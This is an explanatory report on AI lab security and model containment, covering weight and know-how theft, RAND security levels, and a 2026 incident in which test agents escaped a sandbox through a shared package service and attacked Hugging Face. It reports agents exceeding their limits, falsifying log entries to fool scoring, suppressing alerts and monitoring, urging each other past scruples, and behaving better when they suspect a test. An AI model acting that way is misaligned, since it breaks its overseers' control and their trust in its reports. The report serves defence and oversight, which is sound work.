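For keeping secrets, a leak like this is as bad as a theft, and perhaps worse, because everyone gets a copy instead of one thief. "Not a security breach" is accurate in the sense that nobody broke in. Weights are less likely to leak this way, because files that large would be hard to overlook in a software update. A misconfigured storage system is a greater danger to them, because it can expose a large file as easily as a small one.

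Reminding staff to be careful has limited value when they repeat the same task hundreds of times. Suppose that a lab publishes 500 updates a year and each has a 0.1% chance of including something secret. The chance of at least one leak that year is 39%. If an automatic check catches 95% of these mistakes before publication, the chance falls to 2.5%. The check can compare each update with a list of the files it should contain, which causes little delay.

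Making files private by default can help even more, because forgetting to change the setting then delays a blog post instead of exposing it. A lab can also regularly search its public systems for exposed files, as an outsider would. Nolan points out that AI coding tools make such files much easier to find, so a lab can no longer count on a mistake going unnoticed until someone corrects it.

### Know-how has no vault

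An attacker who can't reach the weights may try to learn how the lab made them. From 2012 to 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months, according to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues. At that rate, a developer using methods two years out of date needs about eight times as much computing power as one using the latest. Stealing the latest methods could therefore save a rival a lot of money and time.

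A thief can use stolen weights immediately but gets only one model. A stolen training method can improve every model the thief builds afterwards, if the thief has the computers, data and engineers to use it. A criminal group would probably prefer the weights, while a well-equipped foreign lab might prefer the method. Protecting only one may therefore do little against an attacker who would accept the other.

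A lab can keep weights in a few guarded places because most staff never need to open them, but researchers need know-how to do their jobs. Even the most valuable ideas can be easy to leak. Participants in the RAND study said that the attention mechanism of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, could have leaked through an overheard phone call.

Fortune (2024), citing The New York Times, reported that an intruder had entered OpenAI's internal messaging systems and obtained details about its technologies. OpenAI told its staff in April 2023, but the public didn't learn of the breach until July 2024.

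OpenAI's code has raised similar worries. The company kept most of it in a single store, and staff complained that this let engineers read too much of it, according to the Reuters report carried by AsiaOne. The store's size and complexity may once have deterred some attackers, but an AI agent can now search it for them. The five people who described the store to Reuters also said that OpenAI had kept much of its research documentation on GitHub, a code-sharing service, and Slack, a messaging service.

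OpenAI replied that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate stores with strict access controls. It added that the shared store doesn't contain all of its code, critical details of its models or their weights. Both accounts can be true, because strict controls on the weights would stop someone who could read the shared store from copying a model, but that person might still learn a lot about how the company works.

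### What RAND's experts thought

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues published their study of these problems on 20 July 2026. Ten of their 20 experts had attended the workshop in May 2025, and the other ten contributed separately. The researchers also interviewed eight experts. The experts rated both attacks and protections. The researchers then compared the two sets of ratings and adjusted security levels that were too weak or too strong.

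Of the study's 44 attack vectors, 38 come from RAND's earlier work on model weights. Five of the six new ones involve people talking or watching: drawing information out of someone in conversation, learning it from a former employee, reading over someone's shoulder, surveillance from inside the building, and surveillance from outside it. The sixth is planting data that would make a trained model give away secrets.

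The experts rated several weaknesses as highly feasible for every class of attacker to exploit, including exposed login credentials, wrong settings, former employees and compromised software suppliers. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues explain that these attacks succeed mainly because of defenders' mistakes, so the attacker doesn't need much skill. Anthropic's wrong setting and the attack through TanStack came almost a year after the workshop and give the ratings some support. But those were incidents that somebody noticed and a company confirmed, and quieter kinds of theft may be just as common.

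The panel probably knew more about attacks than about how the defences would affect research. Only one of the 20 participants specialised in AI research, and only one in AI safety.

### Copying a model by asking it questions

A rival can get some of a model's abilities without stealing its weights or the know-how behind it. One way is distillation, which means training one model on another's answers to many questions. Labs distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper ones. A competitor can pay for ordinary access to another company's model and try to distil it, though doing so usually breaches the terms of service. The resulting model may fall short of the original, but making it costs much less than developing those abilities from scratch.

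In early 2026 Anthropic reported campaigns of this kind against its Claude models, with millions of exchanges spread over thousands of fraudulent accounts. The campaigns are hard to spot because each account carries so little of the traffic. If a rival divides ten million questions among 20,000 accounts, only 500 are sent from each, and many honest customers send more than that. The lab has to look for groups of accounts that send similar questions, use similar payment methods or began activity at about the same time.

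Labs can also limit what each answer reveals. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, which is valuable for training another model because it shows how to reach the answer. *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals* (Townsend, 2026) reports that Xint found a flaw in OpenAI's process for condensing long conversations. The flaw had let researchers move reasoning from one model to another, which could make distillation cheaper.

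A lab that sells useful answers cannot completely stop distillation. It can make copying slower and more expensive by checking who its customers are and closing suspicious accounts, though this will also inconvenience some honest customers.

### Dividing up the know-how

The main defence against leaks of know-how is compartmentalisation, which limits each person and system to the information their work requires. Suppose a lab has 20 secret techniques and 1,000 researchers who can read about all of them. If an attacker has a 0.1% chance of recruiting each researcher, there is a 63% chance of recruiting at least one, who can then hand over all 20 techniques, so the attacker gets 12.6 techniques on average.

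Suppose the lab splits the researchers into ten groups of 100 and gives each group two techniques. The attacker still has a 63% chance of finding a recruit somewhere, but only a 9.5% chance of finding one in any particular group. The average loss falls to 1.9 techniques because each recruit knows much less, even though compartmentalisation hasn't made anyone harder to recruit.

The benefit shrinks if some people or systems can see into every group. Senior managers and the engineers who maintain the code store may need this access. An internal AI assistant that searches all the company's documents for anyone who asks can remove the separation between groups. Security staff at frontier labs told the RAND researchers that this was a growing concern, and the engineer accused in the recording-device case allegedly used such a tool. The assistant should have only the permissions of the person using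 it.

RAND's five levels for protecting know-how add compartments gradually. Each level includes the requirements of the levels below it, and a lab also has to meet a suitable level for protecting its weights.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | How the lab divides information | Other effects on daily work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | No formal division | Very few |
| 2 | Individual professionals | Teams share sensitive research only with those who need it | Security training, approved channels for sensitive messages |
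| 3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Named compartments with access lists, and monitoring of what passes between them | No personal devices or removable storage for AI research |
| 4 | Leading state groups in standard operations | Encryption and the operating system keep compartments apart, even from administrators | Travel rules, publication reviews, remote work only from approved places |
| 5 | The most capable states in top-priority operations | Isolated facilities, and nobody works across the top compartments | No remote work on the protected research, possibly living quarters on site |

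The first two levels are mostly ordinary good practice. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues compare the third with what defence contractors and other regulated companies already do. The fourth and fifth would change how a lab operates and might require government help. Secure buildings and vetted staff can take years to arrange, so a lab that may need them has to start planning well before an attack.

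RAND doesn't recommend a security level for every lab, and it accepts that a lab might reasonably choose level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its know-how. The split makes sense because strictly protecting a few files affects fewer people than strictly protecting conversations and documents. But an attacker who wants the lab's abilities, rather than one particular model, will then probably target the know-how.

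### Slower research

Compartments slow research because ideas often come from combining work in different areas. A researcher who can't see another team's failed experiment may also repeat it. The RAND experts disagreed strongly about whether the higher security levels were worth the slowdown, though most on both sides accepted that strict security worked and that it slowed research. The panel also divided by profession over physical measures such as soundproofed rooms and shielding against radio signals. Some experts from conventional cybersecurity doubted that these were worth the money, while most of those from intelligence work considered them essential against states.

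Suppose that compartments slow a lab's research by a tenth, or 1.2 months of progress a year, and that a theft would wipe out a six-month lead over its rivals. The compartments are then worthwhile only if they cut the yearly chance of such a theft by at least 20 percentage points (1.2 ÷ 6 = 0.2). A cut that large is possible for a lab facing a 63% risk but not for one facing a 5% risk. Nobody has published good figures for either the slowdown or the risk.

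This calculation includes only the lab's lead. Some methods could help people with few resources to build dangerous capabilities, and most of that harm would fall on people outside the lab. Strict compartments may be justified for those methods even if the lab itself loses more than it gains from them. A lab can limit the disruption by compartmentalising only the few techniques that matter most and leaving the rest of its research open to its staff.

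### Less outside scrutiny

Rules against sharing secrets can also stop outsiders from checking whether a lab's models are safe. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026) quotes the company as saying an investigation had found "they violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". OpenAI denied dismissing them for raising safety concerns.

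The researchers disputed this in a letter to the company's safety oversight groups. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that Korbak said the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, a non-profit evaluator. OpenAI had brought METR in to investigate the Hugging Face breach, and Korbak said talking to METR was his job. According to the letter, Balesni was working with other companies to keep AI systems monitorable, and had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. He believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests.

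OpenAI has not said publicly what information the researchers shared, so outsiders can't tell whether the dismissals were justified. The researchers may have broken a reasonable rule, even with good intentions. Either way, an employee who can't tell which conversations with an evaluator are allowed has a strong reason to avoid them all. According to the letter, the dismissals had already discouraged open disagreement about safety.

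A lab can reduce this problem by agreeing in writing, before an evaluation starts, what its staff may share and who can approve sharing anything else. The approver shouldn't be responsible for the project under review, because a manager could otherwise use secrecy to hide bad results. RAND's second level includes whistleblower protection, so a lab that adopts the level's secrecy rules without that protection hasn't met it.

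The lab can also bring evaluators inside a compartment instead of sending information out to them. The three researchers urged OpenAI to keep its promise to allow outside safety monitors in the company. An attacker could try to recruit these monitors too, but adding five of them to a compartment of 100 people raises the chance that someone there is recruited from 9.5% to only 10%.

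## When the contained model is the one looking for a way out

A contained model already runs on the lab's machines, so it doesn't have to recruit anyone to get inside. It also loses nothing when an attempt fails. Making each route take more work does little to deter it, because it uses the lab's computing budget and the lab has often trained it to keep working until it finishes a task.

Labs also run many copies of a model at once, each working as an agent that runs commands and uses software tools by itself. Suppose each copy has a one in 10,000 chance of finding a way out during a test. With 20,000 copies, the chance that at least one finds a way out is 86%. If better software cut each copy's chance to one in 100,000, this would fall to 18%. If the copies can exchange messages, the first to succeed can show the others how.

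Agents work too fast for a person to check each step. In its own analysis of the July 2026 attack on its systems, Hugging Face counted roughly 17,600 automated actions in two and a half days, or about five a minute, according to The Decoder. A person who spent ten seconds checking each action would have needed about 49 of those 60 hours.

Early writing on containment was at least as concerned with the person guarding the exit as with the software.

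### The person at the gate

In 2002 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, tried to find out whether a person could keep a persuasive AI confined. He played the AI in a text conversation, and a volunteer who felt sure they wouldn't let it out played the gatekeeper. Under the rules he published in *The AI-Box Experiment*, the gatekeeper had to keep talking for at least two hours but could refuse for any reason or none. His first two volunteers both let him out. He later played three more games for larger stakes, won one, lost the other two and stopped.

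These games show that a person can persuade a confident gatekeeper to give in. They are very weak evidence of how often that would happen, since three wins in five games are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 15% to 95%. The players kept the conversations secret, so nobody else can study what worked. The gatekeepers also knew that nothing dangerous would happen if they gave in, and a real gatekeeper would not know that.

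In *Thinking Inside the Box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) argued that an AI that only answers questions might be safer than an unrestricted one but would still be potentially dangerous, partly because people read its answers and act on them. They reasoned about possible systems and ran no experiments, so their paper identifies the human reader as a way out but can't be used to estimate how hard that route would be to exploit.

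In *The AGI Containment Problem*, Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy (2016) asked how to build an enclosure for testing systems at least as intelligent as people. They warned that such a system might have reasons to tamper with its test environment, copy itself onto the internet, or convince its operators to do something dangerous. They too had no such system to test, but their list covers both software and people, which makes it more useful to a defender than a contest with a single gatekeeper.

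All three assume that someone can let the model out. A lab can weaken the argument by preventing the people who talk to the model from changing its permissions, and by showing those who can change them only a short written request.

### How persuasive models are

Researchers have since measured how persuasive real models are. In *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi et al., 2025), 900 people debated either another person or GPT-4, and some opponents received basic personal details about the participant. When GPT-4 had these details, it was more persuasive than human opponents in 64% of the cases where the two were not equally persuasive. It had no reliable advantage without the details.

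A quiz experiment comes closer to the gatekeeper's position, because participants lost money if they gave in to bad advice. In *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (2025), Schoenegger and colleagues paired quiz-takers with a persuader, a person paid to succeed or the model Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When the persuader argued for a wrong answer, the model succeeded about 46% of the time and the people about 35%.

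The largest study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025), tested 19 models on 707 political issues with almost 77,000 participants. Training a model to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive, and better instructions made it up to 27% more persuasive. Both mattered more than the model's size or personal details about the listener, but both also made the model's claims less accurate.

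So a lab has some control over how persuasive its models are, and could leave out the training that makes them more persuasive. But none of these experiments measured how a gatekeeper behaves. The participants gave opinions or answered quiz questions, and none had a colleague to consult or an instruction to refuse. Changing someone's mind about a tax is probably easier than getting an engineer to break a rule. On the other hand, the two comparisons with people used models that are now old, and a model inside a lab could make its case to many employees over several months.

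### Approval without review

A model may not need to persuade anyone if people approve its requests by habit. Anthropic's Claude Code normally asks its user before taking certain actions. The company reported in *Claude Code auto mode* (2026) that users approve 93% of these requests.

That figure doesn't show how many requests the users read. Suppose 5% of requests deserve refusal. A careful user who refused all of those, and another 2% for other reasons, would approve 93%. A user who refused 7% at random would also approve 93%, including about 93% of the bad requests. A lab can tell these users apart with test requests, as it can for colleagues who approve each other's access.

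Other data suggest that people do stop checking each step. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic found that new users let Claude Code approve all its own actions in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. They may have moved from approving every action to watching for trouble, which could be the better use of their attention, but it works only if they notice the trouble before the agent has finished.

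Anthropic responded by having another model check the actions. The checker wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. In a small sample of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone further than its user wanted, it missed 17%. Unlike a person, though, it does not become less careful after thousands of requests. A lab can then reserve human approval for a few decisions, such as giving an agent a new connection to the outside.

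These were customers supervising an agent on their own work, and security staff may be more careful. But in the worst containment failure so far, the agents never had to ask for permission.

### The shared package service

The failure happened during ExploitGym, a test in which a model has to break into a piece of software and retrieve a short code as proof. OpenAI ran it on isolated computers with no direct internet connection. The agents needed to install software packages, so OpenAI let them use Artifactory, a package service made by JFrog that OpenAI hosted itself. Artifactory could reach the internet to fetch packages. Because all the agents shared it, one failure there gave every agent a way out, which is the opposite of what a common layer does.

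According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents used Artifactory to leave messages for one another and, through previously unknown flaws, to reach the internet. They then used credentials that people had left exposed online to attack Hugging Face, and broke into its systems between 11 and 13 July. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. GPT-5.6 Sol, which was on sale with more safeguards, also took part.

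OpenAI invited two employees of the evaluator METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to investigate the agents' behaviour. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had posted more than 70,000 messages and files on their improvised message board, and that about 700 of these agents joined the attack. The investigators had six days on site, and OpenAI chose the period they examined and could remove confidential details. They relied heavily on AI to read the records, so their counts are approximate.

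The agents were trying to pass the test. OpenAI (2026) first disclosed the incident on 21 July and described it as an attempt to steal the solutions, but Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored. According to Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, the agents had found a way to produce the right code for any task within four hours. But they believed that the scoring system would also check how they had obtained the code. OpenAI's version made no such check, so the attack that hundreds of agents made on another company could not have raised their scores.

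Calculating an attacker's expected profit is a poor way to predict what it will do when it misjudges the prize this badly. The lab can instead remove the model's reason to look for a way out. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 were 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Some were probably impossible, and the agents had little reason to give up. OpenAI says it is now expanding training that rewards a model for reporting a broken task or stopping safely.

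### Eight weeks of warnings

OpenAI's staff had several chances to stop this earlier. The dates below come from the company's August account and from its technical report.

| Date in 2026 | What people at OpenAI saw | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team noticed an agent using the message board, and agents reaching the internet against the rules | The significance did not reach the leaders who handled the July response |
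| 27 June | An alert led responders to agents using Artifactory as a message board during ExploitGym | On-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | Artifactory had gone down, and responders found that someone had gained administrator access | They took it offline, cancelled credentials and rebuilt it |
| 7 July | The rebuilt service was running | OpenAI resumed its hacking tests, and agents reached the internet again the next day |
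| 19 July | An alert flagged unusual activity involving Artifactory credentials | Responders began stopping the test |
| 20 July | Investigators found a link to Hugging Face | OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, which had disclosed the attack on 16 July |

In early July, the responders repaired Artifactory without knowing that agents had been cooperating through it for weeks. They treated the failure as a fault in one service, closed the flaws they had found, and restarted the agents that had found them. One part of the company knew who the attacker was, but the part deciding how to respond did not, so it could not learn from the attack.

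The alert on 19 July also concerned OpenAI's own systems. The break-in at Hugging Face had ended six days earlier, and Hugging Face had detected it first. By 19 July, agents were gaining administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters, so the delay gave them time to attack their own developer as well.

### Safeguards in the products but not in the test

OpenAI's customers use its models with several protections that the test lacked, including instructions to stay within bounds and a second model that reviews risky actions. In later experiments, OpenAI found that the instructions and surrounding software from its products made agents more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym. It also ran the reviewing model on records of the incident and found that this model would have flagged most of the dangerous actions.

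The company had left these protections out because it wanted to measure its models' full capabilities. That is a sensible reason to remove refusals, since a model that refuses to hack will score badly on a hacking test, but it is a weaker reason to go without monitoring, which can be done without lowering the score.

OpenAI already had monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works. They covered many training runs and most internal programming, but not this test. OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. This is probably right, because the agents wrote openly about their plans, but the incident is a favourable case for the monitors because OpenAI used what it learned from it to improve its monitoring techniques. The next group of agents may behave differently.

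Reading the reasoning was also safer than relying on records of what the agents did. Wijk and colleagues found that about 7% of the agents whose records they studied had falsified some entries by making one command look like another. The cases they saw were small trials, intended to fool the scoring system rather than people. The agents made little effort to disguise their reasoning, apparently because they didn't expect it to be scored. A lab that punished models for what they wrote in their reasoning could lose this advantage.

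### The e-mail the agents did not send

The agents once came close to seeking access through a person, when one proposed sending a dataset's owner a single polite e-mail to ask for it. That agent raised the ethical problem itself and invited the others to consent or object. The reply was not to contact a real person without explicit consent. OpenAI's account does not describe anyone being deceived into granting access, so the incident does not support the gatekeeper argument. The failures were in the software and in the procedure for acting on warnings.

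Agents persuaded one another. One paused because it thought that running code on Hugging Face's systems was unauthorised. Another then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first took this as permission and carried on. Others refused to take part, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data. But more than 90% of the agents already active on the board joined the attack once it began. A lab that relies on agents to check each other therefore faces the same problem as one whose two guards share a grievance, because the checkers may join in instead of stopping each other.

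The agents' objection to the e-mail is encouraging but offers little protection. Another group might send the message, and a well-written request from an unknown researcher would look ordinary to its recipient.

### Thirty minutes to decide

OpenAI removed Artifactory from the test environment. It now requires separate virtual machines for risky code and two independent layers of network control, so that breaking through one should not be enough. It also requires chain-of-thought monitoring for all training and tests in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. The company paused some training and said the new controls were slowing its research.

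The most important change for staff may be a rule about doubtful alerts. On-call staff have 30 minutes to show that one of the most severe alerts is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. On 27 June, staff found real misbehaviour and let the test continue. Under the new rule, they would have had to stop it if an alert had been classed as severe.

Pausing by default makes sense because a pause costs much less than an escape. If stopping a test costs $50,000 and missing a real escape costs $10 million, stopping is worthwhile whenever the chance that the alert is real exceeds 0.5%. These figures are invented. Frequent pauses also have a drawback, because staff who have to stop work every day for false alarms will start looking for reasons to dismiss alerts. OpenAI is also setting out who may approve a restart, which should make it harder for a team with a deadline to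 restart a test on its own.

Agents working at the average rate of the Hugging Face attack would take about 150 actions before the half-hour deadline. OpenAI aims to notify staff within another 30 minutes of detecting trouble, by which time the agents would have taken about 300. That would still have been fast enough in July, because the agents reached the internet on 8 July and didn't break into Hugging Face until 11 July. A more capable model might need only minutes, so the automatic shutdown that OpenAI is working towards for the worst cases seems necessary.

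The changes did not end the problem, since OpenAI's agents escaped again in September.

### California's lawsuit

On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents. According to Smalley (2026), in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, the state alleges that the company knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment without proper oversight, and ignored obvious signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped. The state also accuses OpenAI of answering subpoenas with little more than public information and redacted messages.

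According to California's complaint, as reported in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. If this is correct, estimates of how often such incidents occur would have been too low by a factor of about three if they were based on public reports. The total includes cases of unknown severity.

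Bonta is asking a court to order changes to OpenAI's practices, the surrender of related profits, and penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, each of the two defendants would owe only $200,000 in penalties. The changes to OpenAI's practices could matter far more, particularly if the court dictated how the company runs its tests.

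OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out for a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, pointed to the technical and independent reports the company had published and to its stronger safeguards (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). No court has ruled on the allegations. Much of what the state says about missed warnings matches OpenAI's own account, so the dispute is mostly about whether the company broke the law and misled the public.

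Boone adds that the complaint cites an early October disclosure by OpenAI that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. Monitoring therefore has to run where the agent has no access.

### Lowering the inclination to leave

A lab can also train a model to be less inclined to use a way out when it finds one, which it can't do with an outside thief. In November, Anthropic reported that its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, escaped less often in controlled tests (Kovacs, *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*, 2026). In a deliberately weakened sandbox, Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for the earlier Mythos 5 (Help Net Security, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, 2026).

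In a test by Britain's AI Security Institute, Mythos 5 had also gone beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Mythos 5's high rate was therefore not only due to Anthropic's artificial sandbox. Repeating the institute's test with Mythos 5.2, on a simulated internet, would be a useful check on the improvement.

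Even a rate of 3.1% is too high for a lab that runs many copies. If every run offered a way out and the runs were independent, there would be about a 50% chance that at least one copy in 22 runs used it. With Mythos 5, two runs would give a 63% chance. A real sandbox should have fewer openings than the test, so training and better sandboxes work best together.

The new model may also behave well because it suspects a test. Help Net Security reports that the model voiced this suspicion more often than other recent Claude models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) cites a separate audit in which such awareness appeared to influence a choice in 43% of the records, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic gives almost no estimate of how this changes the model's behaviour.

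A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose the model suspected a test in 43% of scenarios and never left the sandbox in those. It would then have left in 3.1 ÷ 0.57 = 5.4% of the rest, still far below 39%. If it suspected a test in 90% of scenarios, its rate in the rest would be 31%, and most of the improvement might disappear outside the laboratory. The 43% comes from a different set of tests, so the figure for the sandbox could be higher or lower.

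Results also depend on what researchers count. In *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren*, O'Rahilly and Kaviani (2026) gave Claude models routine tasks in weakened sandboxes, where something outside the sandbox would help with the task. Recent models reached outside in a fifth to a third of cases, but they went on to do something misaligned far less often than earlier models did. The researchers tried explaining the sandbox and its rules to the model, checking its actions before they ran, and giving it a way to report weaknesses. These measures reduced how often models reached outside by up to 96%, which would lower a rate of 30% to 1.2%. Telling a model where the boundary is takes almost no effort, so a lab has little reason not to do it.

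A well-behaved model can still cross a boundary it hasn't detected. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that this happened in the externally run tests in which Claude models got into other organisations' systems. The models' instructions said they were in a simulation without internet access, but a wrong setting had connected them to the internet. Anthropic's first search missed the relevant records of a fourth case, from January, which it found only in August. Training a model to stay inside would have helped only if the model had detected that it was already out. The people running such a test can check the connection before they start.

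## Judging one lab's protection and that of all labs together

Company directors and regulators can't check every connection, so they have to judge a lab's defences from what other people tell them. They should go by the lab's lowest score, not its average. Suppose a lab could stop a leading state group from getting in through its software or buildings, and a criminal group from getting in through its staff, but could stop only amateurs from getting in through a supplier. On a scale of one to five, it would score 4, 4, 3 and 1. The average is 3, but a lone professional hacker could still get in through the supplier.

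### Five security levels

RAND's security levels provide such a scale. SL1 should stop amateurs, SL2 most opportunistic professionals, SL3 criminal groups and insiders, and SL4 most standard operations by the leading state groups. SL5 should plausibly stop most of the few operations that the most capable states treat as top priorities. Each level includes everything in the levels below it.

RAND identified the weakest class of attacker with a feasibility score above 1 on the route that a protection blocks. It then assigned the protection to the security level with the same number as that attacker class.

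| Route | Weakest class scoring above 1 | Level | A protection at that level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tricking an employee | OC1 | SL1 | A second factor at login |
| Bribing or persuading an employee | OC3 | SL3 | An insider-threat programme |
| Financial or legal leverage over the lab | OC4 | SL4 | Vetting of investors |

Under this form of levelling, a lab at SL3 has tried to block every attack vector that a criminal group or an insider could use. It has spent nothing on the eight vectors, out of 38, that only states can use.

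RAND departed from the rule in some cases. Threatening an employee scores 4 for OC3, yet bodyguards for executives and for staff who handle sensitive material appear only at SL5. Hardware login keys appear at SL2, although amateurs can already trick people into giving up passwords. The experts adjusted the levels over several rounds of consultation, partly to add overlapping defences. A lab might therefore reasonably adopt some measures at a lower level than RAND's.

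### People, buildings and suppliers

The table lists some of the main measures that don't depend on the lab's own software. An independent layer is one that should hold even if all the others fail.

| | SL3 | SL4 | SL5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Background checks for all staff, repeated screening for those with access, two approvals for sensitive code | Closer monitoring of those with direct access, occasional integrity tests, a day's wait before changes to the code that guards the weights | Nobody works on the system alone |
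| Buildings | Two locked doors or checkpoints on every path to the machines, regular searches for intruders and hidden devices | No phones or laptops near the weights, and no person or pair can enter without further approval | Several armed guards, frequent inspections for tampering |
| Suppliers | Any supplier that could reach sensitive material must be as secure as the lab | Security review of every program before it may run, audits of hardware | Software written in-house or by an extremely reliable source, similar limits on hardware |
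| Independent layers | 2 | 4 | 8 |

SL3 also limits how much data an authorised person can take out. In one arrangement that RAND describes, up to 50 researchers can run their own code on the weights, but each may take out only one gigabyte of results a month. A large model fills about 1,000 gigabytes, but RAND advises assuming that a thief could manage with a tenth of that or less, because compressed or partial copies may still work well. If 100 gigabytes were enough, one corrupt researcher would need more than eight years to take them out, but all 50 working together would need only two months.

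The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but not about what would stop a state. Some thought SL3 was enough against everyone, and others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. They also disagreed about whether a lab had to limit access to a few dozen people or fewer. A board told "we are at SL4" should treat it as an informed estimate, then ask which attack route has the weakest evidence of protection and which exceptions are open.

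In 2024, RAND thought that nobody could yet achieve SL5. The SL5 Task Force (2026), a cross-industry non-profit effort, wants labs to be able to switch to SL5 within six months of choosing to. The task force has more than 50 participants, including decision-makers at AI labs, data-centre operators and chip suppliers, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*.

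The group's *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) contains 43 controls in ten families, which supplement the US government's general catalogue of security controls. The first version concentrates on buildings, hardware and staff, because a lab that wants these in place by 2028 or 2029 has to start now. It counts a misaligned model as a kind of insider but has no measures designed specifically for one. Under the standard, labs that train one model across several sites may have to carry large amounts of data between them on physical media if they can't secure the network links, which could make such training impractical.

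MATS, a programme that trains AI safety researchers, reports that the team behind the standard is building mock SL5 data centres with frontier labs. These should give a better idea of how much SL5 would slow research, which people have mostly guessed at so far.

### What the companies promise

Outsiders mostly see a lab's safety framework, its published policy for managing catastrophic risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks of twelve companies on 65 criteria, drawn largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion would have scored 54%.

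| Part of the framework | Median score | Score from matching the best company on each criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Treating risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |

Stelling and colleagues count protection against theft, and against a model copying itself out, as part of risk treatment. They wanted each company to set paired thresholds, so that if a model reaches a stated level of danger, its protection must reach a stated strength or the company pauses. Security levels would suit the protection threshold. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Many used phrases such as "may consider" about pausing and left it unclear who would decide. For loss of control, companies typically described research directions instead of protections.

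Seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit. This is a serious gap when security depends on the weakest link, because a team that overlooked a way in is unlikely to find it by reviewing its own work.

The scores measure whether a lab has made a promise, not how good the promise is or whether the lab keeps it. A lab with poor security could therefore score well, and one with excellent security could score badly. The totals are also averages, which can hide a weak link. A framework's exclusions are a good place to start looking for one. A promise to stop criminal hackers that leaves out insiders falls short of SL3, since OC3 includes both. A promise that covers insiders but leaves out states falls short of SL4. The weak link could also be copies held by suppliers or models used only inside the company.

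California's SB-53 requires large developers to publish frameworks, including for models they use only internally. A company that breaks its own framework faces a fine of up to $1 million per violation, though the law doesn't make clear what counts as a violation. The fine may encourage companies to make vaguer promises, since those are harder to break.

### Hiring people to break in

A board can get better evidence by paying outsiders to attack the lab (red-teaming). At SL2, RAND asks for a test by an accredited outside firm. At SL3, it asks for an elite team with a large budget, the lab's designs and code, and an employee's login. The SL3 tests also include attempts to enter the buildings. At SL4, the testers also need experience of foreign intelligence services. One team starts inside the protected area and looks for ways to get information out, while software placed beside the weights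 repeatedly tries to contact the internet.

Hired attackers can't lawfully threaten anyone's family, and a lab would be unlikely to let them offer its engineers real bribes. The lab instead gives them an employee's login, assuming that recruitment has succeeded, and tests how far the recruit could get. The test doesn't measure how hard it would be to recruit someone.

A test limited to software can overstate a lab's security. In the earlier budget example, an attack through software cost $4 million and one through an insider cost $300,000. Testers with $1 million who could attack only through software would fail, so the lab would pass, even though a real attacker with the same money could use the insider. More spending on software would then make the next test result look better still.

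A successful test puts an upper limit on the attacker's cost. If testers reach the weights for $50,000, the cheapest route costs at most that plus whatever an attacker would pay for the help the lab gave the testers. If the testers fail, the minimum cost remains unknown, because they may have missed a cheaper route. Ten people testing for six weeks put in 60 person-weeks, about 1% of the work in an OC4 operation with 100 people working for a year.

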